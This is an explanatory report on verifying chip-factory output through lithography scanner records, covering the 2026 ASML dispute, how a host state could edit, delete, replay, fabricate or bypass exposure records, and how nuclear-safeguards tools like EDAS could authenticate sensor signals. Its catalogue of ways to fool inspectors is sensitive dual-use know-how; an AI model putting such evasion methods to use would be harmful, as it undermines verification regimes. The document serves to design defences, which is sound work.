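# Falsified lithography scanner records: how they could be faked and how they could be made trustworthy

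## Scanner records and the problem of trusting them

A lithography scanner is a machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs that manufacturers cut into computer chips. It also logs what it prints, and an outsider could use those logs to work out roughly how much a chip factory has produced. This matters to any government that wants to limit or track advanced chips. But the country under inspection controls the factory's network, software and staff, so it could alter the logs or invent them. Very little has been written about this problem, but there is a good deal of older work on related problems in nuclear safeguards and the monitoring of nuclear test bans.

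A dispute in June 2026 showed how little evidence is currently available to outsiders. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told senior executives of the Dutch company ASML that Washington believed an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner could be operating in China. ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners, and it is not allowed to export them to China. It replied that it had never shipped such a machine there, nor any part specially designed for one. US officials, speaking anonymously, accused the company of bad faith but declined to show evidence because the information was too sensitive.

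ASML argued mainly that it would be close to impossible for anyone to move an EUV scanner unnoticed, let alone run it. Each scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs some 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds few of them. ASML also circulated a document among officials in Washington. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. The company added that it automatically detects "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet.

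The argument from bulk is good, but it applies only to intact machines that ASML built. The servicing argument is weaker because it depends on nobody else being able to learn the work. The connectivity argument depends entirely on ASML's word, since the signals go to ASML and nothing in the public account suggests that Washington could check them for itself. The 26 retired machines presumably send no signal, so the company has to rely on knowing where they went. Neither side published anything that a third party could test, so the dispute was over which side to believe.

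If each of the 314 machines had regularly issued a statement of its identity and activity that US officials could verify without relying on ASML or its customers, the officials could have checked off those 314 and argued only about the rest. Trustworthy records are appealing because they narrow disputes in this way.

From here on, the host is the inspected state together with the factory operator it can direct. The inspector is whoever checks the host's declarations, whether another state or an international body. The vendor is the company that makes and services the scanner or its light source. In June 2026, ASML was the vendor, China was the supposed host, and the United States was somewhat like an inspector but had no right to inspect. The United States suspected the vendor as much as the host, so an arrangement that simply treats the vendor as a neutral witness may not satisfy everyone.

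### What a scanner does and what it writes down

Chipmakers build a chip in layers, and lithography sets the pattern of each one. A wafer enters the scanner coated with photoresist, a film that light changes chemically. The scanner holds a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. It projects this pattern onto a small rectangle of the wafer, called a field, then moves to the next and repeats the exposure until fields cover the wafer. A scanner exposes each field by sweeping across the reticle, whereas a stepper, an older type of machine, exposes the whole reticle at once. *Photolithography Control System* (2024) explains that the stages carrying the reticle and the wafer must move in exact synchrony while a dose control keeps the amount of light correct. On most machines a field measures at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer takes around a hundred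 fields.

A wafer pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner. The wafer then goes through etching and other treatment before coming back for its next layer. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026), a modern 7-nanometre logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use lenses to focus light of 193 or 248 nanometres from an excimer laser, a pulsed gas laser. The most capable of them, immersion scanners, hold a layer of purified water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. EUV scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, which a laser produces by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. They steer this light with mirrors because almost every material absorbs it. The shorter wavelength prints finer detail, but a DUV machine can come close by exposing the same layer in two, three or four passes,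 a technique called multi-patterning. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used it to produce and sell 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanner. A count of passes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of machine made them and for which layer.

The scanner's exposure record for each pass lists which wafer it exposed, when, and with what settings, such as the reticle and the dose. An inspector who had all the records and could trust them could count the passes for each reticle and estimate how many wafers of each product the factory had finished. To estimate the number of working chips, the inspector would also need the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which the scanner does not measure.

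### What the published proposals ask of chip factories

Researchers who draft verification schemes for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are very interested in chip factories, or fabs, because so few fabs can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed schemes. Three include fab inspections and six include some tracking of chip production. None of the paper's many policy categories covers establishing that a machine's records are genuine.

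*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most concrete account of a fab inspection. Inspectors who found EUV scanners would know roughly what kind of chip the site could make, and could use the number of lithography machines or the floor area to set an upper bound on its output. An agreement could also provide for continuous monitoring by inspectors on site.

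Counting machines requires no trust in any log, but it gives only a very loose upper bound on production. An immersion scanner of the class that Chinese firms mostly buy prints 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running at the lower rate for every hour of the year, it would make about 2.4 million passes, the theoretical ceiling in the American Enterprise Institute analysis. If a wafer needed 80 passes and one machine made them all, the ceiling would be 30,000 finished wafers a year. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion scanners that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could sustain several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies (a die is a single chip before packaging), and one wafer carries dozens of dies. Even with very low yields, a ceiling that high cannot show whether a factory has kept to a limit. Exposure records could show this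 if they were not falsified.

The proposals barely address whether records can be trusted. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each kind of inspection, and they include doctored logs for data centres, but for chip factories they list only concealing manufacturing capability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers on-site inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips, and shutdowns that outsiders confirm by satellite imagery and electricity monitoring. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that fabs report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to a central registry, but somebody would still have to check those reports against other evidence.

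The fullest treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor fabs from the start of fabrication and halt production wherever monitoring proved infeasible. It suggests monitoring EUV scanners as a key input, but leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has yet written.

The drafters cite precedents from arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant, though the drafters concede that examining a chip from the outside reveals much less. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, is a closer precedent because it required rivals to share raw machine data. Each side handed over almost all the telemetry from its missile tests, along with any playback equipment the other side needed to read it. But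 a missile broadcasts its telemetry in flight, so the other side can intercept it and compare, whereas a scanner's data stays inside the host's building until the host releases it.

Nobody appears to have published a design for scanner attestation, in which the machine would produce cryptographic evidence of its own exposures, though a vendor may have one in-house. Published work on attestation covers AI chips and secure processors, and a scanner design would have to borrow from it.

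### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the data. The smallest change to the data gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing wafer 17 to wafer 18 in an exposure record would change its hash just as completely. But anyone can compute a hash, including a host who has just edited the record, so the hash reveals the edit only if the inspector obtained a copy of the original hash beforehand.

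A digital signature adds a secret, a private key that the signer uses to sign the record's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. If the hash of a record is 4, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The inspector cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If the host has altered the record so that its hash is now 5, the check fails. Real keys are hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the private number from the public ones. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not who that was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes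 this point about AI chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake its report.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software and its readings. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), which covers the protected areas inside processors, divides attestation into a proof that the hardware is genuine and a proof of which software it has loaded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the software check, in which the verifier compares hashes of the device's software with reference values. With a scanner, the inspector might send a fresh random number, say 7319. A module in the scanner would return a signed message containing that number, its own identity, the hash of its software and a tally of 2,150 passes since midnight. The random number lets the inspector rule out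 a reused answer, and the hash lets them check that the module is running the approved software.

All this depends on the host not getting inside the module, and the host has unsupervised access to the machine all year. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) says hardware security specialists generally agree that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. It adds that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. These claims are about AI chips, and a module on a scanner might be more or less secure.

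### Unaltered, complete, true

People tend to confuse three claims when they call data "verified". It helps to separate them, because a record can be sound in one respect and worthless in another.

A record is unaltered if nobody has changed it since it was signed. Signatures are good evidence of this, provided the signing key is safe.

Signatures on individual entries can't show whether the records are complete. Suppose a scanner makes 5,000 passes in a day and the host hands over only 3,000 of the entries. All 3,000 signatures are valid because the entries are genuine, but the inspector underestimates the day's output by two fifths. To reveal the gap, something has to link the entries, such as a running number that the host cannot reset.

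A record is true of the physical machine if a real wafer received real light as the record describes. A signature cannot prove this, because the signing module signs whatever data it receives. One of several ways to cheat is for the host to feed the module invented signals, which it will return with valid signatures. Better cryptography does not help, because the data is already false when it is signed. The inspector needs evidence from outside the record, in the form of a physical quantity that changes when the machine works and that the host cannot easily imitate.

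Even records with all three properties cover only the machines that produce them, so they leave out any scanner that the host never declared. Shah, Dey and Peverieri's Reuters report on the June dispute, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, mentions an earlier Reuters story that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in China. Such a machine would not appear on any ASML list or send ASML any signal. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, and expect this to hold for some years, because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this barrier to weaken as the amount of computing power that an agreement must control falls, and they suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. An inspector could start with a vendor's shipping list to track imported scanners, but would first have to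 find the factory if the host had built the scanner itself.

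## How a host could alter, replay or fabricate exposure records

An exposure record passes through several computers on its way from the scanner to the inspector, and the host owns almost all of them. An administrator can change a number in the factory's database in a few minutes. Getting the electronics inside the scanner to record false data takes much longer and requires people who understand the machine. Designers of safeguards therefore need to know where along this path falsification is easiest.

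### From the sensor to the report

No single sensor registers a wafer pass, so an exposure record depends on a good deal of software from the moment it is created. *Photolithography Control System* describes hundreds of thousands of sensors that feed dozens of networked processors under a central workstation. One controller reads the energy of each laser pulse about 10 microseconds after the trigger, and others handle the stages and the robots that load wafers. The workstation's software assembles the controllers' data into an entry such as "wafer 17, this reticle, this dose, this time."

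Engineers use serial lines between the workstation and the controllers to troubleshoot and load firmware. Anyone with access to these lines and enough knowledge could change what a controller reports. Much of the workstation's behaviour depends on configuration files and a database, which engineers can change without rebuilding the program. The settings include a simulation level, which presumably lets the software run with some of the hardware simulated. If so, an inspector who checked only the program's hash could miss an important change, so the check would have to cover the configuration too.

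The host can also falsify timestamps by changing the clocks. Tools in a fab set their clocks over the network, and the same protocol can synchronize clocks across several fabs. The host would normally run the time server, so it could shift every clock in the building at once. Timestamps from two tools could therefore agree and both be wrong.

The scanner then reports to a factory computer, which stores the results in a database that the host's ordinary IT staff can edit. Even an honest operator might struggle to say exactly who can write to which systems. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (Lapedus, 2020) cites figures from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that a large manufacturer may have 1,500 tools from 75 vendors, with as many as eight computers in one tool and about 30 types of operating system across its fabs. Finally, the host compiles the report for the inspector and can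 type in any figure it likes, which requires no technical access.

### What the factory protocols protect

Most tools communicate with the factory computer through SECS/GEM, a family of standards that sets the format of the messages and how a tool must respond to them. HSMS, a protocol released in 1995, carries the messages over the network. According to the *Standards New Activity Report Form* (2025) from SEMI, the trade association that publishes the standards, HSMS has no authentication, so neither side can check who the other is. If no factory computer is connected to a tool, any software that knows the tool's network address, port and device number can connect to it. An attacker on the network can also read messages, alter them or impersonate the sender. Factories can send the traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, but the protocol does not require one.

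A newer interface for collecting data from tools, known as EDA or Interface A, does better. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026) explains that E132, one of the interface's standards, requires client software to authenticate itself before it can go any further. This controls who may collect data from the tool, but an inspector would need data that the tool has signed and that an outsider can check months later.

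SEMI is also trying to secure HSMS by adding TLS, the encryption that protects websites. The first draft failed in February 2026 because it lacked details on checking certificates, although PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Winter 2026 Update* (2026) records that no voter objected to the basic approach. A second draft failed in May on what the company's *Spring 2026 Update* calls a minor procedural issue. SEMI scheduled a vote on a third for August and September. The delay is understandable because factory software written in 2000 still works with tools built in 2025, and nobody wants to break that compatibility.

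TLS would do little for an inspector even if every scanner had it. It protects a message only on the way to the factory computer, which then decrypts it and stores it in the host's database. Keeping a copy of the encrypted traffic would not help either, because both ends of an open TLS connection hold the same secret keys. The factory computer could have produced any message that the scanner could have produced, so the copy can't prove to a third party what the scanner sent.

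The equipment security standards have a similar limitation. E187, from January 2022, sets basic security requirements for fab tools, and E188 covers the delivery of tools free of malware. Rubow (2025), in *North America Information & Control Committee Fall 2025 Update*, calls both out of date, and by May 2026 chipmakers had withdrawn their support for E188. E191, from October 2024, is closer to what an inspector would want because it has a tool report the name, version and build of its operating system. A draft extension would add running processes, open ports, user accounts and firewall status. But the tool compiles this report itself, so a compromised tool could return the expected list. SEMI also published the first version for the same SECS messages that HSMS carries without authentication.

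These standards are meant to protect a factory from outsiders, such as whoever wrote the virus that got into TSMC's tools during a software installation in 2018, but an inspector worries about the factory's owner. The closest published treatment of that threat is *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, which examines the equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) installs in other people's nuclear plants. Security analysts usually consider a device fairly safe while it is in use, because its owner controls access to it. IAEA equipment is used in the operator's building, so *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* rates this period as potentially high risk. It also warns about changes made during maintenance and delivery, and about false "state of health" data, the messages in which a device reports that it is working properly. Scanners are a worse case because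 they belong to the host, whereas the IAEA at least buys and tests its own instruments.

### Six kinds of falsification

**Editing.** Suppose a fab makes 10,000 passes for an AI chip that an agreement restricts, and the host changes the reticle's identity in those entries to that of a phone chip. The total number of passes stays correct, so counting wafers or laser pulses might not reveal the change. The host needs only write access to the factory database to make this edit, but the original identity may survive in the scanner's own log, in backups, or in the records of the etching and measuring tools that handled the same wafers. The host has to find and change these too. The defence is to sign each entry before it enters the factory network.

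A host can also edit data in transit. GCN reports that in 2021 researchers at the National Observatory of Athens showed this in a laboratory by intercepting traffic between several common earthquake-monitoring instruments and their networks. They obtained valid usernames for the seismographs, and a username and password for a satellite positioning receiver. They altered the waveforms that the seismographs sent, and found that an attacker with a password could change the time in the data, the station's name or the sampling rate. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sends its data through encrypted VPNs, which makes such tampering very difficult, but academic and other independent monitors may not. The experiment didn't involve a scanner, but HSMS has the same flaw, since it accepts whatever data arrives.

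**Deleting.** This needs the same access and less skill, since the host has nothing to make up, but it leaves a gap. If a scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour has no entries for ten hours, either it stood idle or 2,750 entries are missing. An idle machine would usually have left other traces, such as a fault, a repair or a restart. Sequence numbers would show whether entries are missing, provided the recorder also stores its entries so that they can arrive late after a network failure. Otherwise the host can blame the network for the gap. The Athens team could cut off its instruments by flooding them with traffic, and a remote observer would find it hard to tell a deliberate cut from an accident.

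The best-known case of replayed data is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and built to sabotage Iran's nuclear facilities. According to an extract from security specialist Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), reprinted by Quotables (2018), the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them in a loop throughout the attack. The loop showed normal operation to both the control-room operators and the alarm software. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports a major problem in one part of the Natanz plant between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges).

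In the Stuxnet attack, an outsider deceived the plant's own staff. A host could deceive an inspector without breaking in, because it already has a position between the recorder and whoever reads the record, as well as a stock of old data.

The fresh random number that an inspector sends in attestation would expose a host that resubmitted last month's signed reports. It would not have exposed Stuxnet, which fed old readings to the legitimate control program. That program kept running, so it could have answered any challenge correctly and signed the answer. Freshness therefore has to be established where the signal is measured, rather than at the computer that writes the report.

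Replay can also happen without hacking. In February 2000, Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate reported that workers at the Sellafield nuclear site had falsified quality-control measurements of fuel pellets, in part by copying figures from earlier batches. Staff had noticed in 1999 that the data for different batches looked too similar. Replay typically leaves exact repeats, which stand out because real measurements always vary a little, but a careful forger would add some variation.

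**Fabricating.** A host under a production limit may fabricate records to fill the hours left empty by records it deleted, or to show months of apparent activity for a scanner it has moved to an undeclared site. To fabricate signed records, the host needs the signing key or control of the module that holds it.

Inventing a convincing machine log is much harder than inventing a production table. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2022) used 12 sets of logs from real lithography machines, each with between about 23,000 and 107,000 messages of 215 to 437 different kinds. A fault in one subsystem can also trigger messages in others. In one example, a particular message appeared several times before the position sensors on a wafer-loading robot showed any fault, and did not appear at other times. A forger would have to reproduce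 many such connections, including some they don't know about.

The inspector may not know about them either. A standard anomaly detector run on all the message kinds found the known fault in only 5 of the 12 machines. It found the fault in 11 after the data was narrowed to 40 relevant kinds, chosen with the help of the robots' sensor readings. The study was looking for failing robots on similar machines, and a careful forgery may be harder to spot. A host also holds years of genuine logs, so it could alter the logs from a real week instead of inventing them. The defence is to require the host's logs to agree with records that it cannot edit.

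A host could feed false signals to a recorder that works correctly, producing false records with valid signatures. It would need access to the wiring or firmware between the sensor and the recorder, and enough knowledge to make the signals plausible. The scanner's dose control partly limits this attack because it depends on the true energy of each pulse, so falsifying the reading at the sensor would spoil the host's own wafers. The host would have to falsify only the branch of the signal that leads to the recorder. The traces are physical: a broken seal, a disturbed cable, or a laser more worn than its recorded pulses can explain. A recorder that takes its signal right beside the sensor, inside a sealed enclosure, leaves the host the least room to substitute a false one.

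**A host could run the scanner with the recorder off or bypassed.** This may be the easiest fraud if the recorder is a separate box, because the host may need only to reach its power supply or a cable. A scanner that runs unrecorded for one hour a day at 275 wafers an hour makes about 100,000 extra passes a year, enough for some 1,250 finished wafers at 80 passes each. If the recorder regularly sends a signed "still running" message, missing messages would reveal that it had stopped. If the recorder stays on but is disconnected from the scanner, it will record the scanner as idle, and the inspector would have to notice the heat or electricity use of a supposedly idle machine.

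A stronger defence would be an interlock that prevents the scanner from exposing wafers unless the recorder is working. Haddal and colleagues point out that software can re-enable any feature it can disable, perhaps without the user's knowledge. Similarly, software could disable an interlock that is itself implemented in software. Fabs could also reasonably object to an interlock. SEMI warns that a security measure that is harmless in an office can upset the timing of a production tool, and a faulty recorder that stopped a scanner would be very expensive. Only the vendor could realistically build an interlock into the machine, and it would want to be sure that the recorder almost never fails.

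### Data that only the vendor can see

Data hidden from the host may work against it in nearly all of these frauds. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, who writes as an engineer with 30 years in lithography, describes a stream of machine data that "even the fabs running these tools can't see". ASML uses it to develop its machines. If that is right, a host that edits its production records leaves this second set of data untouched, and it can't make the two agree because it doesn't know what the second one contains. An inspector with ASML's cooperation could compare them.

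How long the data would stay hidden from the host depends on how it is protected. It might be encrypted, kept behind a service password, or stored in a format that only ASML's software can interpret. A state that has the scanner in its own building could probably get past a password before long. Encryption would work better, but an attacker inside the machine could read the data before the scanner encrypts it.

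Encryption also doesn't show that data came from the scanner. If the scanner encrypts its data with ASML's public key, only ASML can read the result, but the key isn't secret, and anyone who extracts it from the machine can use it to encrypt invented data. If the scanner and ASML share one secret key instead, a host that extracts it can both read the genuine data and produce false data. To show that the data came from the scanner, the machine needs its own signing key, which the host must be unable to extract. Even without breaking any encryption, the host can withhold files, resend old ones or feed the machine false signals.

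@lithos_graphein does not expect the secrecy to survive either. The author opposes the MATCH Act, a US bill that would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and, in the Senate's version, end their servicing. The author estimates that 350 of these machines operate in China, and argues that if ASML had to abandon them, a local toolmaker could take them apart piece by piece and would gain access to the data. Someone arguing against the bill may overstate this danger, but the reasoning implies that ASML's presence protects the data at least as much as any technical barrier does. A host that needs ASML's parts and engineers has a reason not to break in. That reason disappears if the servicing ends, and weakens if the host learns to do the work itself.

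In the one report of someone taking such a machine apart, Asia Times relays a claim by the commentator Brandon Weichert that a Chinese firm dismantled an ASML DUV scanner, could not put it back together, and called ASML for help. Weichert is the only source for the story. If it is true, the firm did the job clumsily and ASML found out. A state laboratory with a spare machine and years to try could do better.

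Vendor-only data would probably reveal tampering by a fab manager who alters production figures, but might well not reveal tampering by a state that has prepared for years. It is most useful for checking past activity, because the host cannot change copies that reached ASML's servers outside the country before it decided to cheat, even with full access to the scanner.

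## Copying the signal close to the sensor

The host can tamper with the data at every step between the scanner's sensors and the factory database, so an inspector would want to copy it as close to the sensor as possible. The host could then falsify the copy only by tampering with the sensor or the short cable before the copying point. A designer has to decide early where to make the copy, because that choice largely determines how much equipment the inspector must guard.

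*The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a nuclear monitoring system with long, unprotected cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised their readings. After the flaw was found, the plant needed several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit, a casing that shows whether anyone has opened it, and inspectors then had to check the conduit and its seals. Most of this would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been nearer the sensors, because signed data can travel over unprotected cables. In at least one installation, signed data crosses the host country's own network and is stored on its computers. The IAEA's security reviews assume that the adversary is the plant operator with the state's support. Inspectors of a chip factory would have to make the same assumption about its operator.

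The inspector could also install separate sensors, which would give better evidence. *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) presents copying as a complement to independent instruments for plants that lack the space or money for a second set. Space would be a serious problem in a scanner, and few chipmakers would let an outsider put a new detector in the light path.

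### How the EDAS box copies a line

Secure branching means sending the inspector a signed copy of an operator's sensor signal without disturbing the original. The best-documented system is the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS). Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed it with the European Commission, which includes the Euratom nuclear inspectorate. In *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, Ross, Baldwin and colleagues explain that they wanted to run the software on the chip that takes the measurement, but this wasn't possible with existing instruments. They settled for a box near the instrument's serial port, connected by a short, protected cable.

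These cables mostly follow RS-232, an old standard in which a voltage between +3 and +15 volts stands for 0 and one between -3 and -15 volts for 1. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a box of 9.5 by 6 by 4 centimetres that plugs into such a cable. The operator's wires run straight through it, so the signal still arrives if the box loses power. A resistor on each tapped wire leads to a receiver, which converts the voltages to 0s and 1s. These cross a one-way isolation barrier to a small commercial computer board, which handles only the copy and cannot send anything back onto the operator's line.

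The board collects bytes until it has a set number of them or a set time has passed. A barcode reader sends a short burst, which ideally stays together in one packet, while a laser range finder sends data continuously, so the board has to cut the stream somewhere. It then adds the time, the box's identity, the direction of travel and a packet number, signs and encrypts the packet, and sends it to the inspector's computer. It also sends regular heartbeat messages to show that it is working. The board does not interpret the data, which keeps its software simple but means the inspector has to work out later what the bytes mean.

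### What each side required

*Enhanced Data Authentication System*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists five operator requirements and five inspector requirements. The operator's most important requirement is that the box be noninterfering, meaning that it may not drop, delay or alter any data. The box must also be fail-safe, so that a fault in it leaves the line working, and benign, so that the inspector can never use it to send commands to the operator's equipment. It must be consistent with the plant's instrumentation standards. The operator must also be able to bypass the box by physically taking it out of the line at any time and for any reason.

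The inspector needs a copy that is accurate (identical bit for bit) and complete (covering both directions and any parallel data paths). It must be authentic, so that the inspector knows it came unchanged from the agreed point, and confidential, so that third parties can't read it. It must also be meaningful, because a perfect copy of the word "on" will mislead the inspector if the operator's staff privately take it to mean "off".

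The operator's right to a bypass conflicts with completeness, and noninterference conflicts with accuracy. The clash over accuracy came up in the laboratory.

### Laboratory tests

Sandia wrote a simulator that sent data through the box at 300 to 115,200 bits a second, both in bursts and continuously, and a script compared the copy with the original byte by byte. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the testers ran the same data with the box attached, removed and switched off, tried to push data from the box onto the operator's line, and left the system running for long periods. After some software fixes, the prototypes passed every test.

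These tests mainly showed that the box works when nobody is attacking it. The authentication test checked that genuine packets carried valid signatures, and no test on the published list involved feeding the box false signals or opening its case. Thomas and colleagues say an inspectorate may want its own vulnerability assessment before accepting the device.

The testers also identified an error that they could never reproduce. The sender and the box time the bits with separate clocks, which drift apart, so the box could occasionally misread a bit. The component's manufacturer put the probability far below one per cent even in the worst case. An error in the last digit of a weight hardly matters, but a single wrong bit can change one cylinder's identifier into another's, because "P" is 1010000 and "Q" is 1010001 in the standard character code.

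Ethernet and USB correct such errors by having the receiver request the data again. A box that may only listen can't make that request, so its copy could contain gaps or errors that the operator's computer has repaired in its own copy. The inspector and the operator would have to agree in advance how to treat these mismatches, or an innocent error could look like fraud.

### Nine months at Springfields

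The field trial ran from March to November 2015 at Westinghouse's Springfields nuclear fuel plant in the United Kingdom. The team put one box on a barcode scanner and another on a weighing scale, at a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which the plant turns into fuel, enter and leave. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighings and missed none. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

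The trial is good evidence that secure branching can run in a working plant without bothering the plant's owner. It is weaker evidence of reliability at high volume. The trial recorded 1,361 events in nine months with no misses, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 450, at 95 per cent confidence. A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour, with about 100 fields on each, makes nearly 1,400 exposures in three minutes.

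The trial also provides little evidence about cheating, because the operator was cooperating and the team checked the box's data against the operator's own records. An event missing from both would have gone unnoticed. The team could also have copied the signal closer to the sensor. The scale sent readings continuously to a weighing terminal, but the team had agreed with the operator to connect the box after the terminal, which passed on a weight only when the plant's system requested one. A dishonest operator could have put a cylinder on the scale without requesting a reading.

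*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes several faults that the trial exposed. The box's clock reset whenever the power failed. The box could not detect when someone unplugged the operator's cable or sent data over wires in the cable that were supposed to be unused. An operator could have used either gap to move data past the box. The signing key also needed better protection, including an enclosure that would show tampering.

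The next version had a battery-backed clock accurate to five parts per million, an error of less than half a second a day. It could also detect a disconnected cable and activity on the spare wires. The parts cost roughly $350 a box in a batch of ten. These prototypes were still in testing in December 2016.

### Which scanner signals to copy

Nobody appears to have published a trial of secure branching on a scanner, so applying the Springfields results to one is an untested inference. An inspector would have at least four signals to choose from.

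| Signal | What a copy would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Laser trigger line | When the scanner triggered each pulse | Whether light came out, and whether the pulse was for a wafer or a calibration |
| Pulse energy monitor | That the laser fired, and how strongly | Whether a wafer was in place, and which pattern it received |
| Wafer stage position | The sweep across each field, so about 100 sweeps per wafer | Whether the light was on |
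| Reticle handler | Which reticle the machine loaded, and so which product and layer | Whether the label on the reticle is honest |

The pulse energy monitor looks like the best single signal to copy on a DUV scanner, because the scanner needs a true reading to control the dose. The scanner also needs true stage positions, since false ones would ruin the pattern. It will probably print just as well with a false reticle label, but an inspector would still want the reticle signal because it is the only one of the four that directly shows what the factory is making.

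An inspector could copy the light reading at two points in some scanners. *LASER-ILLUMINATED STEPPER OR SCANNER WITH ENERGY SENSOR FEEDBACK* (European Patent Office, 2005) describes a design with one detector near the reticle and another at the laser's output. Pulses detected at the laser but not near the reticle never reached a wafer, so comparing the two readings would help the inspector separate test firing from production.

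The signals are more useful together. At Springfields, a single weight did not show whether a cylinder was full or which way it was going, but if the same barcode was scanned weeks later with a different weight, the difference would show how much material had gone in or out. In a scanner, a hundred stage sweeps that coincide with a hundred bursts of pulses would be good evidence of a wafer pass. To fake one, a host would have to forge both signals and synchronize them.

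Speed is the main obstacle. Lithography lasers can fire 4,000 or more pulses a second. If each reading took 6 bytes, which is a guess, one reading per pulse would come to about 190,000 bits a second. That is more than the fastest rate in Sandia's simulator tests, but well within the 1.5 million bits a second that the newer box can handle. Six stage readings of 4 bytes each, taken 10,000 times a second, would exceed that limit. A one-gigabit link, common in modern equipment, can carry more than 600 times as much as the box can copy.

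Signing would become a problem too. The newer box signs data in blocks of up to 128 kilobytes, taking about 5 milliseconds for each. A full block takes 700 milliseconds to arrive at the box's top speed, so the signing chip is mostly idle. Over a gigabit link it would arrive in about one millisecond, and the chip would fall behind. A faster chip could presumably solve this, but the tap is harder to speed up. A fast link has little margin between its voltages, unlike RS-232, so even a small extra load on the wire can cause errors. Proving to a chipmaker that the tap doesn't interfere would therefore be much harder than it was at Springfields.

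The designer could instead have the box count pulses and sign only a total every second. This would cut the data to very little and reveal less about the factory's process, which a chipmaker would guard closely. But the box would have to interpret the signal, so both sides would need to trust its software to count correctly, and the inspector would lose detail that might expose a forgery. The trigger line would also need a different input, because it carries electrical pulses rather than bytes. Tech Briefs' *authenticated sensor interface device* describes a related instrument that accepts voltage levels as well as digital data, for uses such as process and power-grid monitoring. It is unclear whether it could keep up with a laser.

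### Bypasses and false inputs

A chipmaker would almost certainly insist on the right to bypass the box. The inspector can accept this if every bypass is detectable. National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia's *Non-intrusive data authentication systems and methods*, the patent text for EDAS, describes how the newer box detects an unplugged cable from the loss of normal signal voltages. An agreement could then count bypassed hours as full production. At 275 wafers an hour and 80 passes per finished wafer, ten hours of bypass would add about 34 finished wafers to the host's account, which gives the host a reason to bypass the box rarely.

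A careful host could evade the voltage check by cutting the cable on both sides of the box, attaching a device that feeds the box a plausible signal, and routing the real signal around it. The box would then report an idle scanner while the dose control still received the true reading. Only protecting the cable and connectors, or splitting the signal inside the sensor itself, would prevent this. The patent text proposes that sensor makers build the copying electronics into their products, which would leave no exposed cable between the sensor and the box. In a scanner, the vendor would have to do this.

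A built-in branch would still sign whatever the sensor measured. Thomas and colleagues concede that the inspector at Springfields could not even tell from the data what was on the scale. A host that had moved a scanner to a secret site could leave the scanner's energy monitor behind, shine a cheaper pulsed light on it, and get readings with valid signatures.

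## Secure hardware modules inside or beside the scanner

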